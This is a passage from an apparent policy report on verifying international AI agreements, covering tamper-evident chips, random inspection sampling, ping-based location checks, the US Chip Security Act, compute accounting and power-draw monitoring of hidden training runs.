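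The enclosure protects both components. For verifying past work, Petrie and Aarne require only that it be tamper-evident, so that nobody could interfere with many devices unnoticed. To guarantee future behaviour, it would also have to detect an intruder and permanently disable the chip before the rules could be removed. To protect secrets, it would erase the chip's keys and data.

Protective enclosures for chips are hard to engineer. A recent Nvidia chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the barrier. A larger enclosure, perhaps around a whole rack, is easier to design, but it contains more parts that might need repair, and a single breach would expose many chips. Petrie and Aarne conclude from the public literature that a determined state could probably defeat even the best existing enclosures, though with great difficulty. Nobody outside government seems to know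 what that would cost per device. The cost matters a great deal for a treaty because a state that wanted to train a large model would have to pay it thousands of times.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that building FlexHEG functions into all the leading AI chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the transition would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Fitting devices to existing chips would be faster, but an owner might find those devices easier to disconnect.

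### What a lock would still leave to find

The case for substitution assumes that every relevant chip has a lock. Baker and colleagues point out that compliance-locking gives assurance only after someone has located the world's chip factories, and perhaps its older AI clusters, by other means. A single factory secretly making unlocked chips, or a stockpile of them from before the agreement, could supply the cluster in the mountain, and locks on other chips wouldn't help find either source.

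In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, their companion report on treaties, Aarne and Petrie (2025) list three conditions that would have to hold for governments to do without even a registry of chips. Every device would have to be perfectly tamper-proof. The mechanism would have to block every violation, so that governments never needed to identify and punish an offender. And nobody could have any reason to worry about chips outside the scheme. Aarne and Petrie think these conditions might hold eventually, but very probably not when governments first rely on the technology.

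Instead, they propose random on-site inspections of

- FlexHEG devices, to check for tampering and confirm who controls them
- other AI chips, in case someone is gathering them into a powerful cluster
- data centres, to look for unregistered clusters
- chip factories, to make sure that no line is producing unregistered chips
- the machines that make chips, to confirm that they are where the register puts them.

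The plan requires inspectors to travel a great deal, even though two of the technology's leading advocates wrote it. But all of these inspections are routine, not challenge inspections.

### Six security problems, and progress since 2025

Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust, and gave six reasons. Developments since then have helped with some of these problems more than others.

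1. The track record is mixed. People with physical access to commercial devices have defeated their security features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technology. Phones have improved, however, which suggests that sustained investment can work.
2. Chip companies neglect good security practice. They rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their designs, and Nvidia's AI chips lack a separate module devoted only to security. There is some progress here. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes how a German laboratory tested finished chips of OpenTitan, an open-source security design, on the assumption that the attacker was highly capable and had the device in hand. OpenTitan is a candidate for the guarantee processor. It is far simpler than an AI chip, so the tests say little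 about Nvidia's products.
3. Security competes with speed. Extra protection can slow a chip down or delay its release. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* finds that the market has been moving the wrong way for a treaty, towards confidential computing that costs very little performance but gives up resistance to physical attack.
4. The verifier may not trust the suppliers. This has barely changed, and the systems in *EnclaveX* and the Blackwell study both still rest on keys that the manufacturer controls.
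5. The verifier may not trust the premises. *PAL\*M* assumes that the Nvidia chip is sound and leaves physical attacks out of consideration. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for guarding valuable models, does require chips that protect a model even under physical attack and run only signed code. That gives manufacturers a target, but it doesn't show that anyone has met it.
6. Manufacturers often can't repair hardware flaws after a chip has left the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

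The clearest progress has been in scale. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published in August 2026, describes a system that encrypts the links between several chips and attests to them as a group. Ansari's account from April, which described confidential computing on AI chips as limited to one chip at a time and therefore useless for attesting to a large training run, is now out of date. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, extends encryption to an entire rack, though customers don't yet know whether its attestation works as promised in daily use. A signed report covering a whole cluster now looks much more achievable than it did a year ago. But these advances mostly protect honest customers from snooping, and do little against an owner willing to take the hardware apart.

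Some researchers avoid having to trust the AI chip by moving the monitoring into separate devices outside it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) and Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* both take this approach. The external devices need protection from tampering too.

### Why someone has to look at the chips

Ansari argues that a treaty shouldn't wait for tamper-proof chips. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably alter a few chips whatever their makers did, but altering thousands one by one would be prohibitively expensive. Tampering would only need to leave evidence that somebody could find later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, using seals, cameras and perhaps attestation. It adds that these chips help detect violators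 but do not prevent tampering.

Inspectors can't rely on the chip's own reports to find that evidence, because the purpose of tampering would be to make those reports look normal. If inspectors waited for suspicious behaviour, they would miss the most successful cheats. They have to inspect chips that appear to be working properly, and choose them at random so that the owner can't keep the altered ones out of the sample.

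It is possible to work out how many they need to check. Let f be the share of chips that someone has tampered with, and q the chance that an inspector who examines a tampered chip notices. A single random check then exposes tampering with probability fq and misses it with probability 1 − fq. The chance that n independent checks all miss it is (1 − fq)^n, so

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − fq)^n.

For a 95 per cent chance of detection, n has to be about 3 ÷ (fq).

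| Share of chips tampered with (f) | Sample if inspectors always notice (q = 1) | Sample if they notice half the time (q = 0.5) | Sample if they notice one time in ten (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |

The total number of chips doesn't appear in the formula. If the sample is a small part of the whole and the tampered share is the same, 300 checks are as informative about a million chips as about 50,000.

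For a treaty, the absolute number of tampered chips matters more than their share, since a training run needs a certain amount of computing wherever it takes place. Suppose a government alters 3,000 H100s, enough for a training run at the EU's threshold, and scatters them among a million declared chips. The tampered share is 0.3 per cent, and inspectors who always notice tampering need a sample of about 1,000. Among ten million chips, they would need about 10,000, which is also one chip in a thousand.

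That seems manageable. If a pair of inspectors took half an hour to check each chip, one pair would need 500 hours for 1,000 chips. Ten pairs would need a little over six eight-hour days, not counting travel. At q = 0.5, the work would double. The inspectors would also have to finish before the training run ended, so inspections spread evenly over a year could come too late.

The calculation depends on conditions that a host could undermine. Inspectors must draw the sample from a complete list of chips, and they should name the chips only on arrival, because a host with a week's warning could replace them. If someone has tampered with whole servers, examining all eight chips in one server reveals little more than examining one chip, so 300 independent checks require chips from 300 different servers.

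The least certain number is q. Inspectors could estimate it by having a friendly laboratory tamper with some chips and counting how many they detect, but a rival's laboratory might be better at hiding its work. If the rival had a technique that left no visible trace, q would be zero and no sample would be large enough. Inspectors could also raise false alarms. If they wrongly suspected one sound chip in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 would produce about three false alarms, each a potential diplomatic incident.

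Hosts can also explain away a missing chip by saying that it failed and was scrapped. Aarne and Petrie would require owners to send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and to account for any period when a device was switched off. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip could send a frequent signal that all is well, so that investigators could follow up on any that stopped. If many chips stopped signaling at once, or the host couldn't produce several that inspectors had picked, the other side would have good grounds for a challenge inspection and would know which site to inspect.

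Random checks are much less likely to catch small violations. According to Aarne and Petrie, a government would need to compromise many chips to break rules on developing models, but only a few to break rules on adapting or using them, and perhaps just one to steal a powerful model from inside the scheme. For a 95 per cent chance of finding a single server of eight altered chips among a million, inspectors choosing chips individually would have to examine about 310,000. For violations that small, governments would have to rely on enclosures that disable the chip, or on informants.

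A seal also would not reveal that someone had compromised a chip before it left the factory, because the seal would be intact. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose stationing observers at the factories and testing about one in every thousand finished devices, some of them in microscopic detail. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, this testing would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, rising to 95 per cent if it contained 3,000.

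## Remote location checks compared with physical visits

A chip's signed reports don't show where it is. Location verification partly fills this gap by checking the chip's location remotely. American researchers and officials have worked on it mainly to catch people smuggling AI chips into China. Their work includes a direct cost comparison between a hardware mechanism and inspectors, which is rare in this field. But the result may not apply to treaties, because a government cheating on one has options that a smuggler lacks.

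### How a delay limits distance

The leading method is ping-based location verification. The verifier sets up trusted computers, called landmark servers, at known places around the world.

1. A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature.
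4. The verifier works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

Since the signal has to go there and back,

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a signal's round trip to the chip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which would lower the limit to about 1,000 km. A verifier who suspects cheating should use the larger figure, because a radio link between towers carries signals at nearly the full speed of light.

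| Round trip | Limit at light speed | Limit through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 milliseconds | 30 km | 20 km |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 4,000 km |

A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in southern China, which is about 2,000 km away. If the landmark were in Hanoi, roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, an answer would have to arrive within about 1 millisecond to rule out China. With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

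The signature makes the timing trustworthy. Any computer can answer an ordinary ping, the short message engineers use to test a connection, so a machine next to the landmark could answer on behalf of a distant chip. In a signed check, only a holder of the chip's key can answer, and it can't sign the random number before receiving it. Someone who extracted the key could still cheat, so Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead.

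The limits are looser in practice because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip takes time to compute its signature. Every millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the limit. The verifier could subtract an allowance for signing, but too generous an allowance would let the owner move the chip further away unnoticed. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

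Satellite positioning is much more precise than timing checks but easier to defeat. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an owner can feed a chip false GPS signals, and real ones often don't get through a data centre's walls. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that timing checks were harder to fake, and that developers could probably add them to chips cheaply using software alone.

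### Slow replies and silence

An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the landmark, while a slow reply leaves a larger area where it might be. If a chip takes 40 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, it could be anywhere within 6,000 km, including China, India, Japan and much of Australia.

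*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that slow replies help the verifier, because a suspiciously large area of possible locations would alert the authorities. That works only if compliant owners' chips usually answer quickly. *AI Compute Governance*, a proposal on the web forum LessWrong, warns that network congestion would cause false alarms. Chips also stop answering when they break down, lose power or go into storage.

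The verifier can reduce the problem of network delay by querying the chip repeatedly and keeping only the fastest reply. If congestion spoiled nine replies in ten and the delays were independent, the chance of 100 spoiled replies in a row would be 0.9^100, or less than one in 30,000. Real delays aren't independent, since a damaged cable can slow every reply for a week. If a chip stays slow for a month, the verifier should ask why, but the cause may be innocent.

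Inspectors could find out whether the chip has moved by visiting its registered address. If the chip is there, the alarm was false. If it isn't, they will know that it is missing but not where it went. A request for a challenge inspection of the new site would need a location, which the slow reply doesn't provide.

### CSET's comparison with inspections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, relies on trade records, intelligence, tips and visits to foreign buyers. These methods catch smugglers, but CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, found them insufficient for AI chips, which often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching a user (Feldgoise, interviewed in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and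 resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025.

The researchers reviewed five categories of method:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which covers GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based checks.

The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. They recommended that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

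They then compared the cost of the two methods that had passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. The abstract of the companion cost article, from CSET, concludes that the best approach would probably be a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections would be especially useful for following up, and that ping-based checks have serious limitations of their own.

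Remote checks do so well because, once the landmarks are running, a server can query every chip every day, while inspectors have to travel to each site. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes on-site inspections as effective but labour-intensive. It suggests that accredited private auditors could do some of them, though no accreditation system exists yet.

With this many scenarios, the ranking doesn't depend on a single guess about, say, the price of a visit. But chips found per dollar is a measure for an enforcement agency with a limited budget, and a treaty's verifier might want a different one. If remote checks cost $1 million and found 1,000 diverted chips, while inspections cost $20 million and found 10,000, the remote checks would find twice as many chips per dollar. A government worried about a rival's secret training run might still pay for the inspections,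 because the 9,000 chips that the remote checks missed could be enough for the run.

Inspections can fail too. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British security institute BISI, describes how buyers can pass an audit by showing inspectors non-working replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. Ping-based checks would help, since a replica has no key and couldn't sign a reply. An inspector could send a challenge to every server in a sample on the spot. The two methods catch different tricks, which is a better reason to combine them than cost alone.

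### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make location checks a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The bill would require advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" when exported, and would require exporters to report evidence of diversion or tampering.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill lists about four kinds of mechanism from which the Commerce Department would choose, including ping-based verification and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved address. A chip could therefore satisfy the law without ever answering a ping, or without an inspector ever seeing it.

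Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits. An owner who knows the date can avoid being caught by bringing the chips back for the day. Suppose instead that visits come at random, once a year on average, and an owner moves its chips away for six months. The chance that at least one visit falls within those six months is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. With an average of four random visits a year, it rises to about 86 per cent. The committee's wording would allow random visits but wouldn't require them.

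The deadlines are also long. Commerce would have a year from enactment to require the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original version. It would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. A law passed in December 2026 might not lead to improved mechanisms until the end of 2030. Rehman notes that these are upper limits, so officials could move faster.

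One optional clause in the bill, which matters more for a treaty than for stopping smuggling, would let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that this should be compulsory, partly because a future agreement could use the records. They would be a start on a chip registry, but the bill's requirements apply only to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. That leaves a large gap, because China would presumably want to check the chips in American data centres first.

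### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, though never in writing, that of course they could implement chip tracking. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions about his account.

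Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date, but it is hard to maintain that location checks are infeasible when the largest supplier plans to impose them on its customers.

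A second objection comes from Nvidia, which fears that foreign buyers will suspect any tracking function of being a back door (a hidden way for outsiders to get into the chip) or a kill switch that could turn it off. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* replies that neither timing checks nor the bill require either feature. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports the bill, adds that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also points out that chip operators already track power use and temperature, which can reveal when a customer is training a model. This reveals much more than confirming that a chip is within 50 miles of its registered address.

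These replies address the technical worry better than the commercial one. A customer in Malaysia might accept that a ping can't shut down its servers and still prefer a supplier that doesn't report to Washington. CSIS raises the possibility that tracking will push buyers towards other suppliers. If that happened, more of the world's chips would end up outside the American scheme.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues instead that a chip's location reveals little without its context. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's local customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. That is correct, and more timing data won't supply that context. But even a rough location helps officials who have nothing else to go on. Tim Fist, a former engineer and the director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress,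 a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS had no idea which exported chips to investigate first. Country-level checks would let it set aside the chips that had very probably not been smuggled and concentrate on the rest.

### The bill's position in early December

Congressional leaders moved the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills into the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the first steps and China's objection in July. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled his support for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported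 that his was the last approval the measures needed to join the package. Congress was expected to release the package within days, so the Chip Security Act looks likely to become law, though it has not yet.

The final wording could still matter a good deal. Faisal describes the measure as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. Inventory tools were among the methods that CSET's researchers judged insecure. If Commerce accepted them alone, exporters could comply with the law using a method that a competent smuggler could get around.

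### When the cheat is a government

CSET studied smugglers, who have to make a profit, so a check that raises their costs can put some of them out of business even if it can be evaded. A government that wants a secret model doesn't need to profit from it, and can control the building, the network and perhaps the factory that made the chips. Nobody appears to have published a test of location checks against such a government, so the following is reasoning rather than evidence.

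Export officials mostly want to know whether a chip is in China, but a treaty's verifier would want to know whether it is in the building on the register. A check that only places a chip within a 20-mile radius leaves an area of about 3,200 square kilometres, which is larger than Luxembourg. A government could move 3,000 H100s from a declared data centre to a warehouse across the city, and all of them could still pass.

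The verifier could get a tighter limit by putting a landmark inside the data centre. But a signal takes only a few millionths of a second to travel a few hundred metres, and small variations in the chip's signing time could hide the difference. The landmark would also be under the host's control. Even the ordinary 20-mile accuracy requires landmarks close to the chips, so a site in Inner Mongolia needs landmarks in Inner Mongolia. If Chinese officials secretly moved one to a hidden site along with the chips, the chips would appear to be at their registered location. The verifier could locate the landmark by timing its replies from abroad, but only to within hundreds of kilometres, so someone would have to visit the landmarks and check their seals. This would take much less work than visiting every data centre, since one landmark can serve all the sites around it.

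A government that controls the network can also slow or block foreign traffic to a whole region and blame a fault or a security measure. A smuggler who cuts off a few hundred chips makes them stand out, but a government can cut off a million, leaving the verifier unable to tell which ones matter. A treaty could deal with this by requiring the host to keep a working connection and by treating a long loss of contact as grounds for a visit, so the remote check would depend on the threat of an inspection.

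Remote location checks cannot work at data centres with no outside connection, which may include military ones. The American bill's supporters face the same problem with commercial data centres, and the Center for AI Safety points to on-site audits as the bill's option for those that are offline. A treaty would probably need routine inspections at offline sites from the beginning.

Chips that a country makes for itself are even harder to check remotely. A government that controlled a chipmaker could have it put the same key in two chips, then keep one at the registered address to answer pings and use the other elsewhere. It could also leave some chips off the register, so that no landmark would ping them.

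The low cost of frequent checks does carry over from the smuggling case. The checks would suit a treaty in one respect, because the IAPS design lets an owner prove where its chips are without letting outsiders track them unilaterally. Each side could run its own landmarks and send inspectors first to any building whose chips suddenly stopped responding. But a chip can stay at its registered address and answer every ping on time while being used to train a forbidden model.

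## Accounting for computing time at declared sites

Compute accounting is meant to expose forbidden work on chips at their declared sites. The verifier works out how much computing time a site's chips could have supplied, subtracts the time that verified jobs needed, and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. The verifier doesn't have to recognise the forbidden job, because a secret training run occupies many chips for weeks and the operator has to explain how that time was used.

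The idea goes back to Shavit, who proposed in 2023 that an owner could show it had not done a forbidden training run partly by proving which runs it had done. In that design, the verifier had to trust the chips' own firmware to save the snapshots. Later designs collect more of the evidence from outside the chips. Shavit also recognised that an owner could cheat the accounting by understating how many chips it had, and therefore wanted the countries that produce chips to track every chip.

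### The sum

The unit is the chip-hour, one chip available for one hour. Take a site with 10,000 H100s and an accounting period of 90 days.

1. Count the chips and multiply by the hours. This gives 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours.
2. Subtract the chip-hours that verified jobs needed.
3. Subtract the hours when chips were demonstrably idle or broken.
4. Compare the remainder with the smallest violation that matters.

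Suppose the agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations, as MIRI's draft treaty would. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a run of that size takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours. That is 3.2 per cent of the site's supply, so the account has to be accurate to about 3 per cent to detect it.

| Size of hidden run | Chip-hours needed | Share of 90-day supply, 10,000 chips | Share of 90-day supply, 100,000 chips |
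|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 694,000 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 10^25 operations | 6.9 million | 32% | 3.2% |
| 10^26 operations | 69 million | 321% | 32% |

A run of 10^26 operations would exceed the smaller site's supply of computing time. Even if every chip worked on nothing else, the run would take about 289 days. At the larger site, the same run would fit into a third of the available time.

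The same violation takes up a smaller share of a larger site's computing time, so the largest sites, which worry governments most, need the most accurate accounting. An operator could also split a hidden run between two quarters or among several sites, so the verifier should carry unexplained hours forward and add them up across a country. Faster arithmetic reduces the margin further, because Nvidia's chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A developer who could train entirely in 8-bit might need to hide only 1.6 per cent.

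An error in the chip count matters as much as an error in the hours. About 320 uncounted H100s, or 40 servers, could complete the 10^24 run in the 90 days even if the site accounted for every hour on its other 10,000 chips.

Idle time is also a problem. If the chips stood idle for a tenth of the period, the idle hours would be enough for three such runs, so the operator needs to prove that the chips were idle. A power meter can help, because a working chip draws much more power than an idle one.

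### How long a job should have taken

To subtract a job, the verifier has to know both that the operator ran it and how many chip-hours it needed. An operator could declare a genuine job, prove every result, and still exaggerate the time it took.

According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilisation (the share of its theoretical speed that a job achieves) can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. They describe three ways to deal with this variation.

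The simplest is to assume that the operator worked efficiently. The verifier counts the operations in the declared job and divides by a deliberately high estimate of the speed the chips could have achieved:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation).

Suppose an operator spends 5 million chip-hours on a permitted training run at 30 per cent utilisation, and the verifier thinks 40 per cent was achievable. At 40 per cent, the run would have needed only 3.75 million chip-hours. The remaining 1.25 million would be enough for almost two runs of 10^24 operations, but the operator's engineers may simply have been less skilled than the verifier assumed. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help honest operators become more efficient, perhaps with compensation. This would help a rival train AI faster, though they expect the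 gains to be limited.

Alternatively, the verifier could estimate total operations from the chips' power consumption and limit how much recalculation the operator may claim. Developers often recalculate intermediate results during training because fetching them from memory would take longer, so the chips perform more operations than the model requires. The third method counts only the hours in which a chip's power use followed the pattern expected of the declared job.

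Operators could also pad a job by claiming to have run the same calculation several times, or by including in the code useless calculations that the chips never performed. The verifier can search for duplicates and inspect the code, but Baker and colleagues consider useless calculations the hardest form of padding to counter.

The calculation is much easier in a commercial setting. IAPS proposes that cloud companies use allocation logs and billing records to calculate each customer's computing, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the seconds they were active. Companies would need to share information, since a customer could divide its work among several of them. This method suits a government monitoring cloud customers, but under a treaty the cloud company itself might be helping to falsify the records.

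### Re-running a sample

The operator shouldn't be able to rewrite a job's record once it knows what the verifier will check, so it sends the verifier a commitment while the job is running. The commitment is a hash, or fingerprint, of the data, like those in a chip's signed reports. The verifier can use it to detect any later change but can't reconstruct the data from it.

The verifier can then check a random part of the work. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one onto a machine it trusts, and runs the declared code on the declared data. If the declaration is true, the result should match the later checkpoint. For a finished model that answers users' questions, the verifier re-runs a sample of those questions. Many scientific simulations also save their progress,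 so the verifier can check them in much the same way as training.

Re-running a sample takes little computing. Suppose false records cover 3.2 per cent of the site's time, each record covers the same amount of time, and a false record always fails a check. By the sampling formula used for tampered chips, 92 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If each check takes one chip-hour, the verifier needs 92 chip-hours to test a site that supplies 21.6 million. At the 100,000-chip site, where the same violation takes up only 0.32 per cent of the time, the verifier needs about 930 checks.

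The weak assumption is that a false record always fails. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to forge one that passes:

- An operator could join genuine pieces of different training runs. A random check would rarely land on a join, so the verifier should run a cheap test for sudden jumps on every piece.
- Code labelled as training could copy in weights calculated earlier and hidden in the data. The verifier would have to examine the code as well as run it.
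- An operator could choose the starting weights or the order of the data to produce a result it wanted. Requiring both to be verifiably random would prevent this.

The requirement for random order doesn't work for some reinforcement learning, because the model learns from attempts it generates during training and this data doesn't exist in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the operator generated the data, but researchers have done only limited testing of these defences.

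Honest records can also fail to match when a verifier re-runs the work, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different answers. In a 2026 working draft for MIRI, Cankaya argues that exact replay is possible if the operator records the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the job among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model. The software is a proof of concept not yet optimised for speed, but a verifier that re-runs only a small sample can tolerate the slowness.

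### Monitoring without trusting the chips

Cankaya's draft combines commitments and re-running in a system that engineers could fit to existing data centres. Neither government has to trust the AI chips or the other's computers.

1. A network tap copies all traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world.
2. The tap turns the traffic into hashes and sends only those to the verifier. The operator receives the same stream and recalculates the hashes to make sure the tap isn't leaking secrets.
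3. The operator keeps the original traffic and a list of the jobs it belongs to.
4. The verifier later selects some hashes at random. The operator loads the matching data into a sealed room inside the data centre, which contains at least three separate sets of computers: one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
5. Each set re-runs the job and checks it against the rules. The room releases a result only if they agree.

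The shared parts are simple enough for both sides to inspect. One is an optical splitter, which in its simplest form is a set of glass fibres fused together so that light from one passes into two. It contains no software or electronics in which to hide a back door.

Taps on a data centre's outside links don't directly prevent hidden work, but they make it harder to get the results out, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which presents a tap of this kind. A forbidden model is much less useful if nobody can remove it or send it questions. Cankaya considers it realistic to restrict hidden channels, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power line, to less than a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, a 2-terabyte model would take about 500 years to leave the building. Guards or cameras would still have to watch the doors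 for storage drives.

Training is harder to monitor than answering questions. A few hundred chips can serve a finished model on their own, so one tap can cover a small group of chips. A large training run may involve the whole cluster, and most of its traffic stays inside the building. Engineers could tap the internal links, but Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on a link between servers could fill a 1-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to record samples or process the data as it arrived. Nobody has yet found a way to confirm from such data that a cluster ran only the declared code.

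Cankaya aims for a system that governments could install within weeks or months for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, that means less than $30 million, and ideally less than $3 million. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is investigating taps and ways to check what a server holds in memory, but nobody appears to have built the complete system.

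Cankaya also doubts that totals alone would be enough for many agreements, because they can't show what a model was used for. That is a good objection if the rule bans using AI for fraud or covert influence, but a verifier checking a limit on the size of training runs needs the total.

### Tests of power measurement in 2026

Power sensors are much more developed than the complete system. In April 2026, Ansari noted that software could recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in a cooperative data centre, but that nobody had systematically tested it against evasion. By November, several researchers had run such tests. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that two earlier studies reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy on ordinary training, but that detection fell as low as 43 per cent against one disguise the software hadn't learned to recognise.

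Kimpson took the opposite approach, teaching the software to recognize the declared work and flag everything else. A current probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The declared work was either answering prompts with a small language model or idling. The experiment also included training disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with the declared work, running both at the same time, or changing the training's timing.

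The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training. In a separate continuous test, it detected all 188 training episodes hidden between periods of declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That is an impressive result for a cheap sensor, but a treaty would be a much harder test. Kimpson used one chip and a model with only 168 million weights, and did not adjust the disguises to beat the detector. The declared work also included no training. At a site allowed to train one model, the verifier would have to tell permitted training from forbidden training, which is a finer distinction than telling training from other work. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours for each chip, a site with 10,000 chips would also produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The verifier would have to ignore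 isolated alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large hidden run should cause.

The most useful finding for inspectors is that a small amount of training in the reference recording, from which the software learns what permitted work looks like, can stop it from detecting one kind of hidden training. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training, or 90 seconds in all, to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, detection of that kind dropped to zero, and the system raised no alarm to show that anything was wrong. Running some training openly as a test wouldn't have revealed the fault, because the software still recognised undisguised training. The verifier therefore has to be sure what the chips are running while it makes the recording.

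Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examine how much hidden work a power meter could miss. They point out that energy is an unreliable measure of computing because some operations use much more of it than others. On Nvidia's A100, the most energy-intensive type of operation they measured used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. An operator can run its declared job efficiently and use the energy it saves for secret work, and its total energy use will still look consistent with the declared job.

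They derive a limit, β, on the hidden operations that a power reading can't rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. Two things restrict the hidden work. It needs energy that the declared job could plausibly have used, and it needs time when the chip is free:

β = min[h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b, (1 − h) × γ].

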